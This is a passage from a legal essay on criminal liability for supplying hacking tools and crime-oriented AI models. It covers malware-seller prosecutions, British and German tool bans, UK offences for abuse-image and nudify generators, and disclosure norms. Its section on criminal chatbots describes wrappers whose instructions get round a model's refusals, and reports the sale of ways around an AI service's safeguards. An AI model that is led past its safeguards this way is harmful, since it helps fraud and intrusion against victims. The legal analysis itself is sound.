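But agreeing to sell something isn't automatically agreeing to commit the buyer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy merely by making the sales. Three years later, the drug company in the morphine case lost because it had encouraged very large orders of a restricted drug. People who sell crime software try to present themselves as ordinary merchants like those in *Falcone*, so prosecutors try to show that they did more than make sales, as the drug company did.

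### Huddleston and Grubbs

Taylor Huddleston, of Arkansas, wrote a remote-access program called NanoCore and sold it for $25. He announced it in 2013 on HackForums, a website where beginners discuss how to break into computers, among other things. Hackers used NanoCore in at least ten countries.

The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One* tells Huddleston's side of the story. He had posted warnings against illegal use and cut off customers who boasted of hacking. He also removed the features for stealing passwords and recording keystrokes, which annoyed his customers. One compared the policy to selling guns in a war zone and allowing only target practice. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told the site that the maker of a dual-use tool is not usually criminally liable without a fairly clear intent to promote the criminal use.

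Prosecutors had better evidence about Huddleston's other product, Net Seal, which controlled who could run a program and helped its seller get paid. Zachary Shames, a student in Virginia, used Net Seal to distribute a program that secretly recorded what people typed. According to the indictment, as quoted in KrebsOnSecurity (2017), Shames paid Huddleston at least a thousand times, and more than 3,000 people used Shames's program to get into over 16,000 computers. Prosecutors also cited group chat logs. Allison Nixon, a security researcher, doubted that Huddleston's bans proved much, because a seller could use such a system to cut off either criminals or people who hadn't paid.

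In July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. He admitted that he had intended his products for malicious use, according to *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, 2017). A judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury weighed his warnings against his business with Shames, so the case doesn't settle how much a sincere effort to stop misuse would help a seller on a criminal forum.

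Prosecutors had a much clearer case against Colton Grubbs. He sold a remote-access program called LuminosityLink to more than 6,000 customers at $39.99 each and described it as a tool for system administrators. But the *Plea Agreement* (U.S. District Court, Eastern District of Kentucky, 2018) lists advertised features that an honest administrator would have little use for, such as using a victim's computer and electricity to produce digital currency. Grubbs answered customers' private messages about how to control victims' computers without detection. He also organised at least nineteen volunteers to give free support, knowing that many of the people they helped wanted to break into computers.

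Grubbs pleaded guilty to conspiracy and two related crimes and received 30 months in prison. He admitted knowing that some customers would commit crimes, which might not have been enough by itself under *Falcone*, but his support work supplied what was missing. A seller who answers a question about avoiding detection learns what one customer is doing and then helps with it, whereas an advertisement only suggests what the seller hopes his customers will do.

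### Hutchins and the charge of selling malware

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, became famous in May 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a ransomware attack that had spread around the world. Three months later the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas. Prosecutors alleged that he wrote Kronos, a program that stole online banking details, and that a partner advertised and sold it. emptywheel's *MalwareTech’s FBI-Induced Tour to Milwaukee, WI* points out that most of the original charges cited a single sale, which the partner had made for about $2,000. Orin Kerr, whose bank-robbery example Judge Krause later borrowed, thought prosecuting someone just for writing or selling malware was unusual and problematic.

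According to emptywheel (2018), Hutchins's lawyers argued that the statute is about what a person uses software to do, so prosecutors could not prove an intent to cause damage by calling Kronos "malware". In early 2019 Judge Joseph Stadtmueller refused to dismiss the charges. He held that the indictment adequately alleged intent by describing Kronos as malicious code meant to damage computers, and that the government could try to prove the intent at trial. The indictment had to meet a much lower standard than a jury would have applied, so the ruling gives other prosecutors only limited help.

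Prosecutors had also used a wiretapping law that forbids people to make, sell or advertise a device if they know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. This law applies to the tool itself, so prosecutors don't have to find a victim. Hutchins argued that a program is not a device, because it can't intercept anything until someone installs it on a computer. Stadtmueller answered that a computer can't intercept anything without software either.

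In April 2019 Hutchins pleaded guilty to two of the ten charges, one of conspiracy and one under the wiretapping law, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). Stadtmueller sentenced him that July to time served and a year of supervision. The judge thought that stopping WannaCry mattered far more than the malware. Prosecutors had also not shown convincing evidence of specific losses to Kronos victims, as KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reported after the hearing.

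Huddleston, Grubbs and Hutchins all pleaded guilty, so none of their cases tested at trial whether selling such a program is enough to make the seller an accomplice.

### Laws against the tool

Many other countries have made it a crime to supply the program itself. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, requires its members to punish people who produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes. The supplier must intend someone to use it for such a crime, but no break-in has to follow. The article explicitly excludes work done for authorised testing or to protect a computer.

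The United States joined the treaty but reserved the right not to apply this article to programs designed mainly to damage data or disrupt computers. That may help explain why its prosecutors still depend so much on charges of conspiracy and aiding and abetting.

In May 2026, Canadian police arrested an Ottawa man accused of running a network of millions of hijacked devices and renting it to criminals. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged him with aiding and abetting computer intrusion, while the Canadian charges include possessing a device for getting unauthorised use of a computer or committing mischief.

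Britain went further than the treaty required. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer an article intending it to be used for a computer crime. Supplying or offering one is an offence even without that intent, if the person believes such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years. In 2018 a London court sent Goncalo Esteves to prison for two years for computer misuse and money laundering. He had sold programs that hid malicious software from antivirus scanners.

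Germany's section 202c, added to its Criminal Code in 2007, covers anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Like section 3A, it has no explicit exception for security testing, although testers often use the same programs as criminals to break into clients' systems with permission. Some German researchers took their tools offline in response. A technology news site reported the government's own information security office to prosecutors for offering a password cracker, but the prosecutors did not pursue the case.

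In May 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear complaints from the manager of a security company, a university lecturer and a computer user, because the law did not threaten what they were doing. The court explained that the law covers a program only if someone wrote or altered it for use in a crime, not merely because it would be useful for one. That purpose must also be outwardly visible, for instance in the program's design or in advertising aimed plainly at illegal use. Even a person who uses real malware to test a system with its owner's consent commits no offence under section 202c, because he is not preparing a crime.

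The German court's reading protects testers better than Britain's belief test does. British prosecutors have guidance to consider whether someone developed an article solely for crime and whether it has a wide lawful market, but guidance protects testers less than a limit on the offence would.

The difference also matters for models if the crime is computer intrusion. Model B, the general model with its refusals removed, would probably fall outside the German law because nothing about it reveals a criminal purpose. In Britain, its publisher might have to explain what he believed his users would do. The researcher who publishes Model D is in more danger, because someone designed those weights for crime and the researcher probably expects some downloaders to misuse them. That expectation can matter in Germany as well, where a person can have criminal intent by knowingly accepting that a crime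 may result. Here too, sharing the weights only with verified testers would be much safer than posting them.

### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement extended their export controls to equipment for "intrusion software". They defined this as software specially designed or modified to evade detection or defeat a computer's protections, so that it can take or change data or make the computer follow outside instructions. Some companies had been selling such equipment to governments that spied on dissidents.

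The members tried to spare researchers by leaving the intrusion software itself uncontrolled. They instead controlled the systems that generate, operate or deliver it, and the technology for developing it. But "technology" includes technical information, so a detailed account of a new flaw could need an export licence. When the US Commerce Department proposed a broad version of the rules in 2015, researchers objected that they might have to apply for permission before warning a foreign company about a flaw in its product, and the department did not adopt that version. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and the United States brought its own rules into force in 2022.

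A model fine-tuned to write intrusion software could arguably count as software specially designed to generate it. If so, the controls might perversely favour releasing Model D's weights to everyone. A researcher who shared them only with selected foreign defenders might need a licence, unless a national exception applied, but one who posted them publicly would not, because the arrangement does not cover software in the public domain.

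### Criminal chatbots

Sellers of criminal chatbots have copied much of the exploit-kit business, including subscriptions and support. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, found that most sellers do not appear to have built their own model. Many sell a wrapper, meaning an interface to someone else's model with added instructions that get round its refusals. Others fine-tune an open-weight model, and some take customers' money and deliver little or nothing. Rapid7 does not estimate how many sellers fall into each group, which would be difficult because they change names so often.

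WormGPT began, by its creator's account, as a purpose-built model. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) traces it to a June 2023 post on a hacking forum. The creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on malicious code, descriptions of software flaws and fraudulent messages. Access cost roughly €60 to €100 a month, and a private version reportedly cost several thousand. More than a hundred news outlets covered it, and in August the creator shut it down and tried to distance himself from what people had done with it.

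Other sellers took over the WormGPT name. Cato Networks, a security company, examined two versions that appeared in October 2024 and February 2025. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other was a wrapper around xAI's Grok. Neither seller had done any new training. FraudGPT, which people use to write scam scripts and imitation login pages, has also become a wrapper, according to Rapid7. Many of the imitators from 2023 refused criminal requests in the way ChatGPT does, which revealed that they were wrappers too.

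SOCRadar bought access to a current version of WormGPT and received it within an hour. The chatbot produced a program for recording keystrokes and a working imitation of Google's login page, but the ransomware it wrote hardly worked. One purchase is a small sample, and SOCRadar places WormGPT at the cheap end of the market. Still, customers seem to be paying mainly for convenience, and those with more skill can run an open model themselves for free.

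New services of this kind keep appearing. *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) describes MessiahGPT, which its sellers market to cybercriminals. A month later, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported on Luciferus, a subscription service. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware.

As of early December 2026, no maker of a criminal chatbot appears to have faced criminal charges for making or selling one. The closest case may be a civil suit that Microsoft filed in late 2024, partly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI service and selling others a way around its safeguards.

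A seller who uses stolen access to an AI model is easier to prosecute, because he commits a crime himself by using it. Rapid7 describes a busy trade in stolen AI accounts and hijacked keys, so a wrapper's seller may be easier to convict than the seller of Model C, who runs his own copy of an open model. But a law against purpose-built models would not cover wrappers, because they run on ordinary models.

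### If nobody can trace a buyer's crime

Suppose Model C writes programs for breaking into computers, and its seller supports his customers as Grubbs did. American prosecutors could probably use the seller's advertisements, training data and messages to prove that he helped customers break into computers and intended to do so.

Prosecutors would have more trouble proving that Model C's maker helped with a break-in. Investigators can recognise NanoCore on a victim's computer because every customer received much the same program, but the code Model C writes may be as hard to trace as its fraudulent messages.

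A charge of aiding and abetting fails unless prosecutors can connect a break-in to the model. They don't have to name or convict the customer, but they do have to prove that somebody committed the crime. They can still charge conspiracy if messages prove that the seller and a customer agreed on a break-in, even if it never took place. A sale to an anonymous subscriber would probably not be enough on its own. A sale to an undercover agent would not be enough either, because federal courts do not recognise a conspiracy between one person and someone working for the government who doesn't intend to commit the crime.

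In Britain the undercover sale might be enough. Section 3A covers even an offer, and its definition of an article includes electronic data, which plainly covers weights. German prosecutors wouldn't need to prove a completed break-in either, but section 202c applies to computer programs. A defence lawyer could argue that weights are only data for another program to use, and German courts are not allowed to extend a criminal statute by analogy. If Model C were built for fraud instead, neither law would normally apply, though Britain has a separate offence for articles used in fraud.

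Arresting the seller may also lead the police to the customers. Michael Hogue helped create Blackshades, a remote-access program that criminals used to attack about a million computers. He agreed to cooperate after his arrest, and The Daily Beast reports that American and European police arrested about 100 users with his help. The seller of a chatbot built for crime may also have records that identify customers. In February 2026 someone posted what he claimed was the customer database of a website selling access under the WormGPT name, with email addresses and payment data for more than 19,000 users.

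## Bans on things made or adapted for a crime

Britain and Germany can punish people for supplying hacking tools even if nobody can trace a break-in to the tools. Similar bans cover other products, including hidden microphones and drug pipes. These bans use a design test, which means they forbid a thing because of what it was made, adapted or marketed to do. In 2026 Britain passed a ban of this kind that covers AI models.

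### Three American design tests

The 1968 wiretapping law that prosecutors used against Marcus Hutchins bans even possessing a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. A Senate report on the bill gave examples such as a transmitter disguised as a martini olive and a microphone hidden in a fountain pen. The report explained that a device was not illegal just because it was small or because someone could adapt it for eavesdropping. The disguise is most of the proof that a device is designed for secret interception, because an honest buyer has little use for a microphone that looks like an olive.

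This law also covers software and advertising. Hammad Akbar's company sold StealthGenie, a phone app that let a buyer secretly listen to another person's calls. The company's business plan named people who suspected their partners of cheating as a target market, though some parents might want such an app for lawful reasons. In 2014 Akbar pleaded guilty to selling and advertising an interception device, and a judge fined him $500,000.

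The federal ban on drug paraphernalia covers items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994) concerned an Iowa shop owner who had sold pipes, scales and powders for diluting drugs. The Supreme Court held that "intended" refers to how people are likely to use an item, not to the seller's own purpose. The seller must know that customers in general are likely to use it with drugs, but prosecutors don't have to prove that the seller knew any particular customer's plans. Courts may consider the instructions that come with an item, how the shop displays and advertises it, and whether it has lawful uses in the community. Similar pipes could therefore be legal to sell at a tobacconist but illegal to sell at a drug-themed shop.

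The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which Eric Corley lost his case, bans supplying a tool for unlocking copy protection if the tool is designed primarily for that purpose, has only limited commercial use for anything else, or is marketed by the supplier for that purpose. In 2004 a federal judge in California applied this law to 321 Studios, which sold software for copying DVDs. The company argued that its customers could lawfully make backup copies of films they owned. The judge rejected this defence because the law concerns what the software does to the copy protection, not what the customer later does with the film. The Supreme Court's *Sony* decision protected video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, but that protection does not extend to tools for breaking copy protection.

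The wording of a ban matters most for Model D, the researcher's copy of a model that someone fine-tuned for crime. Models C and D have the same design, so a "primarily useful" test would ban both. The researcher would have a better chance under the paraphernalia law, because a court could consider who was supplying the model and how. Unless a research exception applied, the copyright law's approach would ban Model D for its original design, even though the researcher had not marketed it for crime.

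### Section 72: generators of child-abuse images

Britain already banned making, possessing or sharing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but not owning a model fine-tuned to produce them. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that offenders were training ordinary image models on abuse images or on the likeness of one child, then selling the results to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

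Section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 closes this gap in England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. It forbids making or adapting "a thing" for use in creating, or helping to create, child-abuse images. It also forbids possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. When the thing is an AI model, prosecutors don't have to find an image it produced or a customer who used it.

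"Thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. A model's weights are plainly electronic information, so a defendant couldn't argue, as one could under Germany's hacking law, that they are only data for another program. "Service" covers a website that lets customers use a model without downloading it. It should also cover a wrapper around another company's model, if someone wrote the wrapper's instructions to get abuse images out of that model. The images include photographs, realistic imitations of them and, except in Scotland, drawings and cartoons that are already illegal to possess.

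The offence depends on what a thing is for, so a general image model is not illegal merely because a determined user could misuse it. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than a thousand abuse images in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Those images may have made some models better at producing such images, but the developers did not train the models for that purpose. The factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A court need not follow the factsheet, but the wording of the offence already protects most developers.

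Baroness Kidron and three other peers wanted to do more about general models. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* records their amendment, which would have required online services, including large language models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create such images. Services already covered by Britain's online safety law would have had two working days to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The amendment, which Section 72 does not include, would have given the developer of Model A, the general model, a duty to act before anyone misused it.

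Someone who possesses or supplies a generator can be guilty without wanting any images. Ignorance is a defence only if the defendant proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the generator was. Someone charged with possession also has a defence if he received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences protect the intelligence services, Ofcom's staff and anyone who proves that he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

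A host does not commit an offence by storing a user's file if it did not know the file was a generator and removes it promptly once it finds out. The section does not require the host to search for such files. That is reasonable for a service with millions of uploads, but a model with an innocent name may stay online until somebody reports it.

The maximum sentence is five years. The offence applies to companies as well as individuals, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Directors who consent to a company's offence are guilty too, and British citizens and companies can be prosecuted for what they do abroad.

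The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026, but by late August the government had not brought section 72 into force. A British minister chooses the date it takes effect in England and Wales. Scottish ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice choose their own dates.

### The ban on child-abuse manuals

Britain already had a similar ban on texts. Since 2015 it has been a crime in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess any item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, with a maximum sentence of three years. But the law's definition of abuse did not include making realistic computer-generated images, so the ban did not cover guides to making them with AI. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found offenders sharing two such guides, one of them about creating new models.

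Section 75 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the ban to these guides, and section 76 creates a similar offence in Scotland. Neither section was in force in late August 2026. Once they are, a person could break one law by keeping instructions for building a generator and another by building it.

The manual offence has a broader defence than section 72. Researchers may keep a manual if they prove a "legitimate reason", which could include academic study. Under section 72, a criminologist who wants to study a generator has to prove that the work was meant to prevent or detect crime.

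A chatbot fine-tuned to give advice on grooming children may fall outside both offences. Section 72 covers only images. To use the manual offence, prosecutors would have to argue that a file of weights "contains" advice that appears only when a user asks for it. American prosecutors would face much the same question under the law against teaching bomb-making. The British argument is reasonably strong if someone trained the model on such advice, and much weaker if a general model gives it only after a user works around its refusals.

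### Section 99: generators of fake intimate images

"Nudify" tools turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought new offences of creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults into force on 6 February 2026. Under section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, it is also an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use as a generator of such images. The maximum sentence is three years, and possession alone is not a crime.

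Denying any bad intention is no defence if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier provided the tool for this use. This test goes further than *Posters 'N' Things*, which required the seller to know how customers were likely to use her goods. An advertisement that offers to undress a classmate would be enough to meet the test.

Some intimate images are lawful because the person in them agreed, but the definition of a generator does not mention consent. Instead, a supplier has a defence if it proves it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool without the subject's consent. The section gives no examples of those steps. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police non-statutory guidance, but a court would have to decide what the defence requires.

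Section 99 puts more pressure on developers of general-purpose AI than section 72. In January 2026 many people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualised pictures. A reasonable person might still think a company supplies a general chatbot for other purposes, but that is harder to believe if the company advertises the feature, or knows that people are using it this way on a large scale and leaves it unchanged.

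### Tennessee, other states and the European Union

Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) of 2024 protects musicians and others from unauthorised imitations. It lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, if the distributor knows that the person has not authorised it. A model trained on one singer's recordings fits this description well. A general voice-cloning program is a harder case because it can copy anybody. The word "function" also creates a risk for researchers, because a singer's cloned voice released to test detection software has the same function as a forger's, even though the purpose is different.

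Texas chose a much narrower test. Since January 2026, the state has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child-abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This test protects developers of general-purpose systems, but a seller could avoid liability by proving that he also wanted customers to make lawful pictures. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, through civil penalties.

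California allows lawsuits over services whose primary purpose is to make sexual deepfakes. It also allows suits against companies that keep such a service running after they receive evidence of what it does. Suing these companies may work better than pursuing an anonymous operator, because the operator still needs someone to process payments.

An early version of Minnesota's bill, introduced in 2025, applied regardless of a tool's primary purpose. It would have barred anyone who controlled a website or program from letting users nudify pictures with it, and set penalties of up to $500,000 for each use. A rule like that can cover an ordinary photo editor. xAI is now challenging the law that Minnesota passed.

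In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to add a ban to the EU's AI Act that combines a design test with a duty to take precautions. It covers systems meant to create child-abuse images, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safeguards against such uses, so a careless developer of a general-purpose model could violate it. The agreement gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

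The Parliament has separately voted for criminal penalties for AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse, as part of a proposed directive. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and has urged the EU to act.

### Model B, Model D and a harmful add-on

Suppose Model B, the general model with its refusals removed, produces images. Its publisher has adapted it, but section 72 applies only if he adapted it for use in creating child-abuse images. Removing every refusal doesn't suggest any particular crime, so prosecutors would need more evidence, such as a description that hints at children. Section 99 is a greater risk for him. If a court decided that he had supplied the model for making fake intimate images, he could hardly claim to have taken all reasonable steps against misuse, because he had removed the existing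 safeguards. If Model B produces only text, neither section covers it.

Sections 72 and 99 would treat Model D differently. Under section 72, the file is illegal to possess because of what C's maker adapted it to do, even though the researcher has a different purpose. He would have to prove that he acted to prevent or detect crime. He might succeed if he shared the file only with police and a few specialists, but probably not if he posted it where offenders could download it. Section 99 concerns the researcher's own purpose in supplying the model. In judging that purpose, a reasonable person would consider his paper and any checks on who received the file.

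The British government is also creating an official route for this work. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explained that existing law stopped companies from testing whether their models could produce abuse images, or at least made testing legally risky. If a model does produce one, the test has created an illegal image. The new scheme lets ministers write regulations that give authorised testers a defence, including when they test whether a model gives advice on grooming. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), says the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the IWF. This should protect established organisations, but an independent researcher would first need to persuade the government to authorise them.

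People often share a harmful change to an image model as a separate adapter file. Section 72 covers this file because it is electronic information and helps to create the images. A ban on complete generators would miss it, because the file does nothing on its own. Having or publishing the original model stays legal. But a person who combines the model with the adapter to create the images has made a generator, even if he did no training.

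The test works less well if someone combines two add-ons that each have a lawful use. Neither add-on was made for the crime, so only the person who combined them is guilty. A host would have no illegal file to remove, and the police might find the combination only by searching that person's computer.

### Would an American ban on text models survive?

Section 72 is easier to defend than most design tests because what the model produces is illegal. In the United States, only some of that output is illegal. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to show child abuse, because people could make them without harming a real child. The government can still ban abuse images of real children, including altered pictures of identifiable children, and the sale of obscene images.

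An American ban could also fail where it covers possession at home. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, relying on a 1969 decision that protects the private possession of obscene material. The government appealed. An American copy of section 72 would therefore be safest if it covered only models trained on real abuse images or made to imitate real children, because a ban on privately possessing other generators would be harder to defend.

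Most text about crime is lawful to write and own. In the Justice Department's view, the government could not ban bomb-making manuals outright, and a model trained to explain bomb-making would produce much the same information. A legislature can't easily avoid this problem by banning the model instead of its output. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it burdened the press. A court that considered a model's output protected speech would probably treat a ban on the model the same way. If the output isn't speech, as Salib and others argue, this objection largely no longer applies.

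A ban would be most likely to succeed against models for ransomware or fraud, but the law would have to name the crime precisely. A ban on models "made for deception" could cover one that writes dialogue for a crime novel. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling depictions of animal cruelty because it was broad enough to cover hunting videos. Congress soon replaced it with a law limited to obscene videos of extreme cruelty.

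Requiring proof of purpose would also help. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist particular unlawful acts. A legislature could similarly forbid anyone to make or supply a model with the purpose of helping users commit bank fraud. Under that law, C's seller would be guilty but D's researcher would not. Prosecutors would have to prove the seller's purpose, which section 72 does not require, but they would not have to show that one of the model's messages led to a particular theft.

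They could use his advertisements and training data as evidence even if the First Amendment protects some of that material. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The village's guidelines treated drug-related literature displayed near a pipe as a sign of what the pipe was for. The Court upheld the ordinance partly because it regulated the sale of the pipes and left the shop free to sell the literature.

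Texas already has a broader rule for text. Its law that covers sexual deepfakes also forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage people to commit crimes or harm themselves. Unlike Hall's proposed offence for race-hate chatbots, it does not single out one viewpoint. But it applies to every crime, and encouragement is closer to advocacy than to instruction, so a developer could invoke *Brandenburg* and argue that Texas must prove the crime was imminent and likely. A law limited to practical help with a named crime would be easier to defend.

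## Refusals by hosts, sellers and fellow researchers

The First Amendment restricts the government but not private companies, so a shop or website can refuse material that no American legislature could ban. Fellow researchers can also condemn a publication that breaks no law. These responses need no court order and can take effect within hours, but one willing publisher or host is often enough to keep the material available.

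### Powell and his publishers

About 30 publishers rejected *The Anarchist Cookbook*, according to CBLDF's *Four Decades Later, Anarchist Cookbook Still Haunts Author* (2015). Lyle Stuart, who specialised in books that other publishers avoided, then accepted it. Sohn's *America's most controversial publisher* explains that many bookshops would not carry such books either, so Stuart sold them by post.

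William Powell became a confirmed Christian in 1976 and soon afterwards asked Stuart, the publisher, to take the book out of print. Shirriff's *Anarchist Cookbook FAQ* includes a statement in which Powell recalled being told that the decision was the publisher's because the copyright was in the publisher's name. Unable to withdraw the book, Powell posted a warning about it on its Amazon page. Newsday's obituary, *William Powell, author of The Anarchist Cookbook*, quotes the warning and puts the book's circulation at two million copies or more, including downloads.

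In December 2013 he again asked for the book to be taken out of print, after a student who had reportedly been reading it shot a girl at a Colorado high school. Billy Blann, whose company had bought the rights in 2002, refused. "We don't ban books in America," he said, according to The Washington Times (2013). But Blann was free to stop printing the book, and doing so would not have been a ban.

Powell died in 2016. Halbert (2022), in *Letting Anarchy Loose on the World*, considers whether his heirs could recover the copyright and withdraw the book. American law lets authors' families cancel some old copyright transfers after 56 years, which would be 2027 for a book published in 1971. If that rule applies, the heirs could stop new printings and demand that websites remove copies, without proving that the book is dangerous. Halbert doubts this would make sense when so many people already have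 the book.

Someone who regrets publishing Model B, the general model with its refusals removed, can delete the original upload without anyone's permission. The repackaged copies would remain, and if he released the model under an open licence, other people would probably have a legal right to keep sharing them.

### What Amazon would not sell

In 2010 customers found a self-published guide for paedophiles on Amazon. The company at first replied that refusing to sell a book because of its message was censorship. It then withdrew the book under threat of a boycott, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Amazon's book bans draws concern* (2020).

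Eight years later Amazon removed a book that printed the code for a 3D-printed pistol, while courts were still considering whether the files could go online. Axios' *Amazon joins private companies in blocking access to 3D-printed gun blueprints* (2018) reported that Facebook had already barred websites that hosted the files, and that some printer makers were using software that blocks the printing of guns. Amazon was stricter than the government had been in the 1990s, when the government controlled encryption code on a disk but not in print.

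After banning a gun book, Amazon went on selling *The Anarchist Cookbook* and army manuals on improvised weapons, as the Washington Free Beacon's *Amazon Bans Gun Book* pointed out. A court would have demanded a reason for treating the books differently, but a shop doesn't need one because it has its own First Amendment right to choose its stock.

### Disclosing software flaws

For decades, security researchers have had to decide what to do when they find a flaw that criminals could use. In the early 1990s, many reported flaws privately to software companies, which ignored the reports. Some researchers turned to "full disclosure", publishing every detail at once, often with working attack code. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaw and that companies repaired their products only when customers could see the danger. But publishing also let any attacker learn of the flaw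 before anyone could fix it.

Most of the field has since settled on coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw to the company first and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, then publishes the details whether or not a fix is ready. This gives the company time to protect its customers and a reason to act. No law requires this. Researchers do it because their reputations depend on it, and because many companies pay for reports and promise not to sue people who follow the rules.

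The arrangement leaves open how soon after a repair someone may publish an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. In March 2021 Microsoft released repairs for flaws in its Exchange email software that several groups were already exploiting. Eight days later a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted an exploit on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub removed it within hours. Because Microsoft owns GitHub, critics suspected that the removal was meant to protect Microsoft's product, and asked whether GitHub would have removed an exploit for a competitor's.

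Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who had pleaded guilty over the Kronos malware, defended the removal. He called it reckless to release a nearly complete attack while about 50,000 servers were still unpatched. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, replied that nobody had found a way to share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but he thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

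GitHub then published a draft policy and asked users to comment. The final version, from June 2021, explicitly allows exploits and malware that have research uses. GitHub can restrict a file when attackers are using the site itself to deliver it during a live campaign. It prefers to do this by requiring people to log in, and the owner can appeal. The rule is more careful than those of many legislatures, although GitHub wrote it only after the decision that caused the dispute.

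Coordinated disclosure works because the company repairs the flaw before the researcher publishes it. A researcher who wants to publish Model D, which has the same weights as a model someone fine-tuned for crime, has no such repair to wait for, because fraudulent emails exploit people rather than a flaw a company can fix. He could still give email providers three months to build a detector before he releases anything. The delay would be worthwhile if detectors trained on the model's messages also recognised messages from altered copies of it.

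### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work.

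The board could only advise. The editors were willing to consider cuts to the papers if the government created a system for sending the full versions to scientists who needed them, for example to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Nobody managed to set one up. Officials would have had to decide which scientists qualified in dozens of countries and trust thousands of recipients not to pass the papers on.

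In January 2012, 39 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board considered revised manuscripts, which made it clearer that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many had feared. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the government had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

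The scientists therefore failed to keep the details secret but stopped the experiments for a year. Few laboratories could do the work safely, their leaders knew each other, and all depended on funders who were watching. People who fine-tune models rarely depend on anyone in this way.

### GPT-4chan

The best-documented attempt by AI researchers to discipline someone over a model concerns Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine learning on YouTube. He took GPT-J, the open model that WormGPT's creator later claimed to have used, and fine-tuned it on about 134.5 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. The board is full of racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts, and the model learned to write similar ones. Kilcher called it "the most horrible model on the internet".

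He then let it post on the board without telling anyone. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) reports that ten bots made 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board. Some users suspected a government operation. Empty messages exposed the bots, which were imitating users who had posted a picture without any text.

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the project and put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He also published code for running the model on a server, but not the code for the bots.

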